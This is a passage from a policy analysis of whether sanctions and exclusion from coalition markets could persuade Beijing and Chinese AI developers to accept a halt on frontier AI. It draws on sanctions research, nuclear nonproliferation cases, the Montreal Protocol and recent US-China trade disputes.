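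Chinese companies also needed Beijing's approval to comply. Beijing could stop ByteDance from selling TikTok's algorithm, and it used TikTok as a bargaining chip in trade talks. A Chinese developer that wanted to accept a coalition's terms for its frontier models would also need Beijing's approval, which would probably be harder to get.

### What the cases cannot prove

These companies are famous, most of them partly because they survived. Choosing cases this way leaves out small exporters that closed after losing their main foreign market.

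The results were different for ZTE, another Chinese maker of network equipment. In April 2018 the Commerce Department cut it off from American suppliers for breaking the terms of an earlier settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. Within a month ZTE had stopped its main operations. It then paid a $1bn fine, put another $400m in escrow and replaced its board, and Washington lifted the ban in July. ZTE spent about a sixth less on research that year. It gave way quickly because it had lost its American suppliers, it knew what Washington wanted, and nobody asked it to stop making network equipment.

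No government asked any of these companies to stop developing a technology altogether. The cases show what firms will give up for market access when governments demand less than that, so they can't establish how large a loss would make a firm accept a halt. It might take a larger loss than any of these companies faced, or no commercial loss might be enough.

The bans also came from one country or a few at a time. Huawei could sell in the Middle East while Britain removed its equipment, and ByteDance could expand TikTok elsewhere after losing India. A coalition that closed the American, European and Japanese markets at once would leave fewer alternatives, but none of the companies here faced one.

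None of these cases involves a company like MiniMax, which loses money and sells a large share of its product in the markets that would close. Huawei and ByteDance had large profits at home, and SenseTime had losses but no significant Western sales to lose. A specialist like MiniMax might cut its research sharply or look for a buyer, and the history of much richer companies gives little reason to rule that out.

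Other events also affected every figure in these accounts. China's 5G programme supported Huawei's network sales, the pandemic reduced SenseTime's sales, and the AI boom would have enriched Nvidia under almost any export policy. Huawei's research spending rose after the restrictions, but it might have been much higher than the CNY192bn it reached in 2025 if the company had kept its foreign customers and its chip supply.

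## Have trade penalties stopped programmes that governments considered strategic?

Trade penalties have rarely made a government give up a weapons programme that was already running, but the threat of them seems to have discouraged several governments, mainly ones that depended on the United States, from starting one. Trade measures also helped bring every country into the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, but joining was cheap.

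A government may decide that a programme is worth almost any loss, so company histories are a poor guide to what it will do, and research on economic sanctions is a better one. Sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or aid that one or more governments impose to make another government change its policy. Market exclusion would be a narrow sanction, because it restricts only some imports.

### How often do sanctions work?

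In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) examined 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000, which they counted as 204 attempts because some had several targets or goals. They gave each attempt two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success, so an attempt could count as a success if the government met part of its goal with modest help from sanctions.

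| Goal of the sanctions | Successes | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change, such as freeing a prisoner | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| Change of regime | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening the target's military potential | 9 | 29 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 10 | 33 | 30% |
| All | 70 | 204 | 34% |

A demand to end a frontier AI programme would belong in one of the two groups listed directly above the total. The success rate for such demands, three in ten, would be respectable if sanctions had produced it, but the successes include the Allied measures against Germany in both world wars, where armies decided the outcome.

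Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, rechecked the 40 successes in the previous edition of the same study, which covered 115 cases. He accepted five of them:

- In 18 cases, he found that force had settled the matter, through conquest, a military threat or a foreign-backed coup.
- In eight, the target had conceded nothing important.
- Six were commercial disputes, mostly over compensation for property that a government had seized.
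- In three, he could not tell what had caused the outcome.

Three of the remaining five concerned small matters. Canada dropped a plan to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, the Soviet Union released six British prisoners, and El Salvador agreed not to free three men convicted of murdering Americans. In the fourth, Nepal agreed not to buy weapons from China after India partly closed their border. The fifth, South Korea's cancellation of a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, was the only one that involved a possible nuclear weapons programme. After also removing unsuitable cases from the failures, Pape put the success rate at about 6%.

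Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of the original researchers, replied that Pape had misunderstood their aim. According to the journal's summary of the exchange, published with Pape (1998), *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*, she said their study asked whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, while Pape asked whether they caused it. David Baldwin, a political scientist at Columbia University, has also explored whether optimists and pessimists about sanctions are talking about different things.

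A coalition that hopes to avoid war would need to know what trade measures can achieve alone, so Pape's question is more useful to it. But the coalition would probably combine a ban with chip controls and diplomacy, and Elliott's question would then matter more.

The two sides also disagree about whether heavier losses produce more concessions. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of its gross national product (GNP) when they succeeded and 1.6% when they failed. They excluded the UN sanctions on Iraq from these averages as an extreme case. Pape considers Iraq the most telling case, because sanctions removed 48% of its GNP for more than five years and Saddam Hussein still did not give in. He argues that nationalism makes people willing to bear such losses, and that modern governments are good at finding substitutes for what they can no longer buy.

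### Threats that never became sanctions

These counts consist almost entirely of sanctions that governments imposed rather than only threatened. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, pointed out that only five cases in the older dataset ended at the threat stage. A government that would rather concede than lose its trade has good reason to concede as soon as it believes the threat, so sanctions fall mainly on governments that have already decided to endure them.

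Suppose a coalition threatens sanctions against 100 governments that are considering a forbidden programme.

| What the governments do | Number |
|---|---|
| Drop the programme when they hear the threat | 60 |
| Continue, and face sanctions | 40 |
| Give up later, under sanctions | 4 of the 40 |

A researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions sees four successes in 40 attempts, or 10%. Counting threats as well gives 64 successes in 100, but that overstates the coalition's effect if some governments would have dropped the programme anyway. If 45 of the 60 that gave up when threatened would have lost interest anyway, then 55 governments would have gone ahead, and the coalition stopped 19 of them, or 35%. To measure the effect of a threat, a researcher must therefore estimate how many governments would have started programmes without it.

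Drezner tested the idea on disputes in which the United States tried to change other countries' trade barriers, labour standards or environmental rules, because threats there are usually public. Many ended before any sanctions began, and these produced larger concessions than the disputes in which Washington carried out its threat. Pape would exclude such cases, because a country that gives way in a trade dispute is only choosing the option that makes it richer. Drezner replies that asking a country to rewrite its laws is a political demand, and that most of the older cases also involved modest requests. His reply is fair, but his evidence can't show whether threats work when the demand is large.

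*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers a much larger set of cases, including threats. Of its 1,412 cases, 567 never went further than a threat. The target gave way at least partly in 27% of all cases, or 41% if negotiated settlements count as successes. On the wider definition, 46% of the cases that ended with a threat succeeded (262 of 567), compared with 37% of those in which sanctions followed (314 of 845).

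Threats therefore did somewhat better, but many of the demands were small. Nearly half the cases concerned only trade. In another 71, the United States threatened members of the International Criminal Court to get them to sign treaties exempting Americans from prosecution. Signing such a treaty was a much smaller concession than closing a weapons programme would be.

### Nuclear weapons programmes

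Nuclear weapons are the nearest comparison to an AI programme that a government considers essential to its security. But an AI programme also promises commercial profit, which could make a government value it more or make the government easier to persuade with trade.

From 1976 the US Congress passed laws that cut aid to countries acquiring the technology to make nuclear explosives, which made a vague American objection a credible threat. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, used this change to address the selection problem. He analysed which countries pursued nuclear weapons between 1950 and 2000, and whether those that depended on the United States, as measured by economic and security ties, became less likely to do so after the threat became credible. He also studied Pakistan's programme and compiled a list of American sanctions cases.

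Nicholas Miller of Brown University found that sanctions had failed to halt nuclear weapons programmes already under way but had deterred governments from starting new ones. Sanctions appeared to fail because they fell on isolated governments that continued anyway, while the countries with most to lose stopped trying. According to Miller, nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

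Other changes in the 1970s also discouraged new programmes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and exporters of nuclear technology tightened their rules after India's first test in 1974. Comparing dependent countries with others helps to remove the effects of these changes, since they applied to both groups. The effect of American military protection is harder to remove, because it gave allies less need for a bomb as well as more to lose by building one. Reviewers of Miller's later book in an International Security Studies Forum roundtable nevertheless found his case for the role of sanctions convincing.

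South Korea and Taiwan stopped programmes that were already running. South Korea's military ruler, Park Chung-hee, started a nuclear weapons project in the early 1970s and then tried to buy a French plant that could have supplied plutonium. Canada and the United States threatened to withhold reactors and the loans to pay for them, and American officials warned that the whole alliance was at risk. South Korea cancelled the purchase in early 1976. Its economy was unharmed because Canada and the United States never had to carry out their threats. Pape counts the case as a success for sanctions, although he considers the causes unclear.

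Taiwan promised in 1976 to stop reprocessing nuclear fuel but continued, so Pape counts the case as a failure. The United States kept up the pressure. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected with evidence of the programme, and Washington made Taiwan shut down the reactor the programme relied on.

Miller argues in his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, that a threat can stop a running programme if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of sanctions. Such a government set p too low in the deterrence condition and raised it when Washington made its position clear. A government that had expected sanctions from the start would have no reason to change its mind when they arrived.

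Pakistan began its nuclear weapons programme in 1972, before Congress had passed the new laws. The United States cut off aid in April 1979, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December and Washington needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance. In 1981 it offered Pakistan a new aid package worth $3.2bn. By the time the United States cut off aid again, in 1990, Pakistan was able to build a bomb, and it tested several in 1998. Hufbauer and colleagues list conflicting interests of this kind among the main reasons that sanctions fail. A coalition that needed an outsider's help in a war or a financial crisis could likewise be tempted to reopen its markets.

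North Korea had almost no trade with the United States to lose. It traded mainly with China, which agreed only in 2016 and 2017 to UN bans on most of North Korea's main exports, including coal, textiles and seafood. North Korea's official exports then fell by more than 80% in a single year, but it had already tested missiles that could reach the United States. At a summit in Hanoi in 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to close his main nuclear site in return for relief from the most damaging sanctions, and Donald Trump refused. The offer suggests that the sanctions hurt enough for Kim to accept a limit on the programme, but he did not offer to give up his weapons.

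### Iran before and after the 2015 agreement

From 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, which can fuel a power station or, at higher concentrations, a bomb. Iran responded by expanding from a few hundred enrichment machines to about 19,000. Pressure increased sharply in 2012, when the EU stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for it. Iran's oil exports fell by about half. In 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to get the sanctions lifted.

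In July 2015 Iran agreed to give up about 98% of its enriched uranium, disconnect roughly two-thirds of its centrifuges and accept close inspection, in return for relief from most nuclear sanctions. *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security, describes the financial sanctions as a success. However, serious negotiations began only after American officials accepted that Iran could continue some enrichment. Sanctions helped to limit the programme after years of failing to stop it.

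Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to it. He restored the sanctions, and his secretary of state issued twelve demands, including an end to all enrichment. Iran's oil exports fell lower than they had under the sanctions before the agreement. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began to exceed them. By June 2025 it had about 440kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further.

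Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. UN sanctions returned in September after Britain, France and Germany triggered them, and in February 2026 the United States and Israel began a larger attack. Pape had noticed the same sequence in earlier cases, where governments often seemed to turn to force because sanctions had failed.

The sanctions on Iran after 2018 were at least as severe as those before 2015, but they came with a larger demand and a less believable promise of relief. Iran had already complied once and lost the benefits. Even before 2018, many foreign banks had stayed away from Iran for fear of breaking the remaining American sanctions. Miller (2019) recommends that sanctions relief be prompt and meaningful, and that governments sometimes lift other sanctions if doing so would help restrain a nuclear programme.

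A contributor to the ISSF roundtable argued that Trump's withdrawal showed how tempting it is for presidents to abandon commitments made by the other party. A halt agreement that relied on an American promise to reopen markets would have the same weakness.

### Trade measures that brought countries into a treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, and related chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Members agreed to ban imports of these chemicals from non-members, then imports of products containing them, and to stop exporting the chemicals to non-members. Every UN member state has now joined, and members hardly ever had to apply the bans.

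The economist Scott Barrett explains why in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). While most countries remain outside such a treaty, a non-member can trade with the others and attract factories that want to avoid the rules. Each country that joins shrinks that market, and beyond a certain number of members, every remaining country does better by joining. The protocol would take effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's CFC use, had ratified it, so no country risked being bound with only a few others. Barrett also considers the threat credible because carrying it out benefited members, by protecting their companies from non-members' chemicals and discouraging production from moving abroad.

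Countries also had little to lose by joining the Montreal Protocol. The American government estimated in 1988 that the protocol would cost the United States about $21bn and bring benefits worth more than $3trn, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It estimated that the country would gain more than $1trn even if it acted alone. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, earned only a small part of its revenue from them and was already developing substitutes. No government regarded CFCs as essential to its defence.

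Joining the Montreal Protocol protected nearly all the trade that its bans threatened. A manufacturer that changed the chemical in its refrigerators could keep selling them in every member country. But a specialist AI developer that gave up its frontier models would get back only its sales of permitted AI. A wide ban on China's large technology groups comes closer to the Protocol, since most of the sales it threatens don't depend on frontier models.

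The Montreal Protocol also let developing countries delay their cuts by ten years, and from 1990 a fund paid their extra costs of switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals. The fund's first budget was $160m, with another $80m if China and India joined the protocol, which both had done by 1992. Members could also keep trading with a state that obeyed the rules without joining. A coalition could copy that exemption for a government that was willing to halt its AI programme but not to sign a treaty led by Washington.

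In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar arrangement for greenhouse gases. Members would adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He modelled 15 regions, each of which joined if membership left it better off. Without tariffs, almost no region cut emissions more than it would have alone. With a target price of $25 a tonne of carbon dioxide, a tariff of about 2% was enough to attract almost every region. At $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff left much of the world outside, because the cost of cutting emissions had risen much more than the penalty for staying out.

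Nordhaus proposed a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside a climate club. He rejected duties based on the carbon content of each import because he considered them complicated and too weak to get countries to join. Market exclusion limited to AI would resemble such a duty, and a ban on all of an outsider's technology exports would be closer to his tariff. His model assumes that non-members don't retaliate and that governments weigh only economic costs and benefits. No group of countries has yet tested his proposal, and the Climate Club that the G7 launched in 2023 charges no tariffs.

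### When do penalties work?

Trade dependence matters less to whether sanctions succeed than one might expect. Hufbauer and colleagues found that trade with the sanctioning countries made up 33% of the target's trade in successful cases and 29% in failures, and the difference was seldom statistically significant. Miller's broader measure of dependence, which includes military ties, shows a stronger link with success. South Korea, for example, could have found other customers for its exports more easily than another country to defend it.

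Friendly relations before the dispute are a better guide to success, especially when the demand is large.

| Relations before the dispute | Success rate, modest demands | Success rate, other major policy changes | Success rate, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 50% | 56% | 46% |
| Neutral | 68% | 29% | 33% |
| Hostile | 13% | 0% | 19% |

These figures come from Hufbauer and colleagues, and some of the groups contain only a few cases. The result for hostile relations, which matters most for China, is weaker than it looks, because seven of the nine successes involved military force or the threat of it. One explanation, from Drezner's *The sanctions paradox* (1999), is that rivals who expect more disputes fear that a concession today will weaken them in the next one, while allies worry about this much less.

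The size of the demand affects almost every result. Pape predicted in 1997 that an oil boycott could make Libya hand over two men suspected of bombing an American airliner, because the issue did not threaten the country's security or its government. Libya surrendered them in 1999, under sanctions milder than a full boycott. In 2003 it gave up its nuclear weapons programme, a much larger concession, but its scientists had made little progress and the United States had just invaded Iraq. South Korea gave up a reprocessing plant but kept its nuclear power industry. A halt would similarly let a country keep the AI that was still permitted.

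Miller's results favour an early threat, which also gives the coalition more time. In the clear or possible successes that Pape examined, concessions came an average of 14 months after sanctions. If a Chinese developer could catch up in around six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated, a ban imposed on the day of the halt would probably work too late, even if it worked as quickly as those sanctions. The coalition would need to make its threat believable before its own members stopped.

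Narrow sanctions succeed less often than broad ones. Hufbauer and colleagues found a success rate of 40% when governments restricted exports, imports and finance together, and 25% when they used only trade controls. CNAS puts the rate at about 40% for conventional trade and financial sanctions and 20% for most measures aimed at particular goods or sectors, which would include a ban on AI products. *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, a study of American aid and sanctions, cites research in which threats of severe costs were far more effective than other threats.

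Sanctions by several countries seem to work better than sanctions by one. In the data that Morgan and colleagues collected, 51% of joint efforts succeeded, against 31% of efforts by a single country. Hufbauer and colleagues found that cooperation made little difference to modest demands, which one large country can often win alone. For major demands, they found that cooperation was much more common in successes than in failures.

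Researchers disagree about how much each of these conditions matters. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues attribute the mixed findings partly to datasets that leave out threats and partly to the choice of statistical model. The advantage of joint sanctions may also be exaggerated, since governments probably find it easier to agree on sanctions against a country that none of them relies on. A coalition that closed its markets to China would include many governments whose exporters depend on Chinese customers.

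## Would losing coalition markets change Beijing's decisions?

A ban on AI sales alone would cost China's economy almost nothing. On generous assumptions, Chinese developers sell about $3bn of AI a year to coalition customers, while China exports about $1.5trn of goods to those countries. Extending the ban to those goods could hurt the Chinese government badly, but China could respond by withholding rare earths that Western factories need, as it did in 2025.

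How much Beijing would give up to avoid such a loss depends on V, the value it places on continuing its frontier programme. Official documents emphasise spreading AI through the economy much more than building the most capable general-purpose models. If they reflect Beijing's real priorities, it would lose less from a halt than many people in Washington assume. But the coalition's own halt would also change V, and might raise it.

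### What does Beijing say it wants from AI?

In April 2025, Xi Jinping spoke to the Politburo, the Communist Party's two dozen most senior officials, about the need to "win superiority in the field of AI", according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He told officials to concentrate on advanced chips and basic software under China's own control, and to direct AI towards practical applications.

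The government published its "AI Plus" policy four months later. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) aims for smart devices and AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It sets no such target for model capability. Improving the models is one of eight supporting tasks, alongside supplying data, building computing capacity and training staff.

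The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which China's legislature approved in March 2026, goes slightly further. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an unofficial translation, includes a promise to keep "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". A box on brain research adds the aim of building a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", and the chapter on computing promises feasibility studies for extremely large computing clusters. But the plan's strongest language, a promise of "unconventional measures", applies only to a list that starts with chips and machine tools and does not include AI models.

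A halt would affect these aims very differently.

| Aim | What would happen under a halt |
|---|---|
| Widespread use of AI agents and smart devices | Could mostly continue, if the agreement let China keep running existing models |
| Robots and factory automation | Could mostly continue as permitted AI |
| Chinese-made AI chips | Could continue, probably with inspectors watching where the chips went |
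| More capable general-purpose models | Would stop |
| Superiority in AI | Would have to come from using AI better, because American models would stay ahead |

Most of what the documents describe could therefore survive a halt. The last line might be the hardest for Xi to accept, because an agreement that froze models at their present level would preserve an American lead. China could still hope to get more out of existing models than the United States does, since it has more factories to use them in.

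### Is China racing to build general AI?

Many analysts think Beijing is mainly betting on widespread use of AI. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) counts 30 mentions of AI in the plan and says the plan focuses on productive deployment. It calls the wording on general AI "deliberately cautious", because the plan speaks of exploring pathways, which implies no timetable or commitment to one method. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) contrasts an American bet on the most capable models with a Chinese bet on cheap, "good enough" ones in wide use. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* and Arcesati's *China's next five-year bet on AI* also describe a strategy of spreading AI through the economy, and Arcesati includes self-reliance in that strategy.

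Others think the plan commits the state to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. The LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* takes this view. One commenter pointed out that the Chinese phrase translated as AGI had appeared in official plans since 2017 and could simply mean general-purpose AI. Someone replied that a five-year plan carries more weight than those documents because its priorities usually affect which officials win promotion. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

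The developers' goals are more ambitious than those in the state documents. The Rhodium Group report *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, told employees in July that the company was still pursuing AGI, and that DeepSeek has the same goal. The report concludes that China has not abandoned the frontier race. Beijing can benefit from these companies' work without sharing their goal, since private investors pay for most of it.

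The main disagreement is about why Beijing emphasises industrial use. Goujon and colleagues attribute this largely to American chip controls, which leave China with much less computing power than the United States. If they are right, Beijing might value frontier models highly and pursue them harder as soon as it had the chips. If Beijing would emphasise industrial use even with plenty of chips, a halt would mean giving up something it never ranked first. Public documents can't settle this, nor would they reveal a secret military programme.

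### Three times Beijing gave something up

Beijing's recent decisions about American chips, a foreign takeover and foreign investors are better evidence of its priorities than its speeches are. In each case it accepted some loss, or appears to have, in order to keep more control over AI.

Beijing probably gave up the most by restricting purchases of Nvidia's chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, which it had designed to comply with American export rules. By September they had told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying some of Nvidia's chips, according to the Financial Times. Washington then allowed sales of a stronger chip, the H200, but Chinese customs officers held up imports in January 2026. Reuters reported later that month that Beijing had approved a first batch for a few large companies. By August Nvidia was assuming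 no data-centre revenue from China. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) also describes pressure from Chinese leaders on AI developers to use domestic hardware.

This looks like a government willing to slow its best developers to build up its own chip industry, which doesn't fit the idea of an all-out race to AGI. But Beijing may have been holding out for better chips, or may really have feared hidden flaws. Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries, so refusing chips at home slowed them less. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). When Washington moved to close off that option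 in November 2026, Beijing protested strongly, which suggests that it had never meant to do without American computing.

The takeover target was Manus, a start-up that made an AI agent. Its founders started the business in China and moved it to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December for a reported $2bn or more. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry announced a review of whether the sale complied with its rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. In April, according to press reports, the state planning agency ordered the companies to undo the deal.

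Beijing probably blocked the Manus deal to discourage other founders from taking Chinese engineers and technology abroad. It may also have wanted something to trade with Washington before a summit. It wasn't protecting a frontier programme, since Manus built its product on other companies' models. The founders and investors would have received the money from the deal, so the Chinese state lost very little directly by blocking it, though foreign investors may become more reluctant to back Chinese start-ups. The case shows that a Chinese developer couldn't count on escaping a ban by moving to a coalition country.

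The evidence about DeepSeek's investors is less clear. Caixin's *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* (2026) reported in May that potential investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round included state-backed funds and Tencent but no foreign investors. Beijing may have insisted on this, but DeepSeek could also have left foreigners out because it didn't need them. American rules already restrict US investment in Chinese AI, DeepSeek is preparing to list in Shanghai, and Caixin describes Chinese investors as rushing to buy into AI companies.

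All three choices suggest that Beijing prefers control to foreign money when the two conflict. But none was expensive for a country with an annual output of more than RMB140trn (about $21trn), so they don't show how much money Beijing would give up for control.

### How much trade would a ban remove?

The table shows the total that Chinese developers might sell to coalition customers in a year. The total is based on the higher assumptions from the earlier estimates, August revenue rates where they exist, and the assumption that coalition customers provide half of Moonshot's revenue.

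| Developer | Possible AI sales to coalition customers, a year |
|---|---|
| ByteDance | $1.0bn |
| Z.ai | $0.8bn |
| Moonshot | $0.5bn |
| Alibaba | $0.4bn |
| MiniMax | $0.3bn |
| Total | $3.0bn |

DeepSeek, Tencent, Baidu and StepFun are missing, but including them would not change the conclusion much. Stan reported an estimate that all Chinese AI models together earn about $10.7bn a year worldwide.

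According to Chinese customs figures, China exported about $3.8trn of goods in 2025. Roughly $420bn went to the United States and $560bn to the EU. Adding Japan, South Korea, Britain, Canada and Australia brings the coalition total to about $1.5trn. AI sales of $3bn equal 0.2% of that total, and even the whole $10.7bn would equal only 0.7%. If the $3bn doubled every year for four years while other exports stayed the same, it would reach about 3%.

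C, the loss Beijing could avoid by stopping, would be smaller still, because a halt would also end sales of new frontier models. So for the government, C grows only if the ban extends to other trade. Each 1% of China's goods exports to the coalition is worth $15bn, five times China's estimated AI sales there.

A wider ban would threaten China's export sales, which Beijing cares about. The five-year plan describes demand at home as sluggish and the contradiction between strong supply and weak demand as "acute". Chinese factories need foreign buyers for what Chinese households don't buy. Goujon and colleagues argue that China can profit from the technologies around AI models, such as connected devices and robots, only if it can sell them abroad. They think restrictions in the largest markets could leave China with idle factories.

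The trade dispute of 2025 showed how well Chinese exporters can adapt. American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145% in April before the two governments reduced them. China's exports to the United States fell by a fifth over the year, or about $105bn, yet its total exports rose by more than 5%. Companies sold more in Southeast Asia, Africa and Europe, and some of the goods probably reached America through other countries.

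China would find it harder to redirect its exports if Europe, Japan and South Korea also closed their markets, because together they bought much more from China than the United States did in 2025. But the coalition would have to do without $1.5trn of imports, so it could not easily keep up a ban on that scale.

### What could China do in return?

China mines most of the world's rare earths and refines an even larger share. Manufacturers use these metals in the magnets inside electric motors, missiles and hard drives. In April 2025, in response to the tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them and for the magnets that contain them. Ford stopped work at a Chicago plant for a week in May because it had run short of magnets, and Suzuki suspended production of its Swift car. The United States and China agreed to reduce their tariffs that month and spent much of the summer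 negotiating over licences.

In October 2025 Beijing announced much broader controls, including on products that foreign companies make with small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. When he met Xi in Busan, South Korea, at the end of the month, China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States reduced a tariff and suspended a rule that extended its Entity List to the subsidiaries of listed companies.

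The Business Times describes the result as a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China allowed critical mineral exports. JPMorganChase also finds that dependence on Chinese materials has made Washington reluctant to retaliate.

Washington tested the bargain on 16 November 2026 with its rule on renting chips overseas, which also requires licences to ship the best chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to bdnews24's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The next day China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. But about a week later Beijing extended its pause on export curbs for three other minerals (gallium, germanium and antimony). The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long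 game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) explains that Beijing is waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule, and that Xi wants stable relations before a party congress in 2027.

Beijing accepted a serious loss of computing power rather than end the truce, which somewhat supports the view that trade gives the coalition leverage. But it didn't offer to limit its AI programme, and it can still retaliate. The pause on rare-earth controls ends on 10 January 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'*.

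The coalition could reduce this risk by building its own mines and refineries. NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* reports Trump's claim in November that the United States would catch up with China on rare earths within ten months. That seems very optimistic, because new refineries usually take years to build. If the coalition closed its markets before it had other suppliers, it would be most vulnerable during the months when it needed to look determined.

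China can also use its own market, and can press coalition members one at a time:

- It bought almost no American soybeans for several months in 2025 and promised to resume purchases as part of the Busan deal.
- After the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, in autumn 2025, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant. European carmakers began to run short of parts, and the Dutch suspended their order in November.
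- After Japan's prime minister suggested that Japan might respond militarily to an attack on Taiwan, China discouraged tourism to Japan and stopped buying Japanese seafood. In January 2026 it restricted exports to Japan of goods with military uses.

A ban on AI alone might bring this kind of response, even though it would cost China little. China couldn't retaliate by banning American AI, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell there, so it would target other industries. A German carmaker might then face a magnet shortage because its government had joined an AI ban mainly to support the United States. The prospect of such disputes lowers p, because Beijing can reasonably expect some members to leave the ban.

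Retaliation also hurts China. Each time it withholds rare earths, its exporters lose sales and its customers have a reason to pay for other sources. This may be one reason Beijing has preferred to suspend its controls and keep them as a threat.

Xi is also looking for partners outside the West. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he announced in July that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization had been founded in Shanghai, and he promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training and seminar programmes. Washington has prepared to warn dozens of countries that joining a Chinese framework could exclude them from the US AI coalition, according to a Reuters report cited in the Hindustan Times' *How US-China AI rivalry is pushing China’s tech industry forward*. Countries that chose China would give Chinese developers other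 markets.

### How would the coalition's own halt change Beijing's motives?

Before a halt, part of V is insurance, because a strong Chinese programme reduces the danger of American AI giving the United States a decisive military or economic advantage. If the coalition credibly stopped, that danger would stop growing, and the insurance would be worth less.

Another part of V is the chance to lead. That chance is small while American developers are ahead and still advancing. If they stop, a Chinese developer could catch up, perhaps in around six months as Scher and colleagues estimate, and then move ahead with no one trying to overtake it. A halt therefore makes leading more valuable to any government that wants to lead.

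The table gives V in invented units for two kinds of government.

| What the government mainly wants | V while the coalition races | V once the coalition halts |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid falling behind | 10 | 2 |
| To lead | 10 | 15 |

Suppose either government would lose 5 units from a broad trade ban and thinks the ban 60% likely, for an expected loss of 3. That is enough to stop the first government if the coalition has halted, but not if the coalition is still racing. The second government continues in both cases, and has more incentive to do so after a halt. A penalty far too small to end a race might therefore be large enough to keep a cautious China in an agreement.

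China's public documents stress using AI and self-reliance, which fits the cautious government better, but Xi's call to win superiority in AI fits the ambitious one. Officials in Beijing may also be divided between these views, and a halt would give a new argument to those who want China to lead.

Taking the lead would be harder than the six-month estimate suggests, because catching up is easier than leading. According to USCC, American companies have accused several Chinese developers, including Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai, of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. During a halt there would be no newer American models to learn from, so Chinese developers would have to make further progress on their own, with fewer chips than their American rivals had.

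Beijing would also value advanced AI less if it considered the technology dangerous. Xi said in July that AI must always remain under human control, and the five-year plan has more on AI safety than any before it. But the newsletter AI Safety in China notes that the only specific risks the plan names are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. Fear of losing control of larger models would give Beijing a reason to stop training them even without a ban, though worry about deepfakes does not.

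Goujon and colleagues think recent AI hacking incidents are pushing Washington and Beijing towards shared rules on releasing the most capable models. The two governments planned to hold their first official talks on AI safety in November. If such talks persuaded Beijing that the danger was real, they could reduce V more than any plausible ban on AI products could raise C.

All of this depends on Beijing believing that the coalition has stopped. If Chinese officials suspected a secret American programme, they would still fear falling behind, and they might worry more because they could no longer see what American developers were doing. They would also consider how long the halt would last. If they expected it to end in three years, continuing would put China ahead when the race resumed.

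### The case for leverage at its strongest

The $3bn figure understates the case for market exclusion. The specialists' foreign revenue is rising so fast that a ban could take away a large share of their research budgets within a few years. But Beijing could cheaply replace the money, and a halt would end many of those sales anyway.

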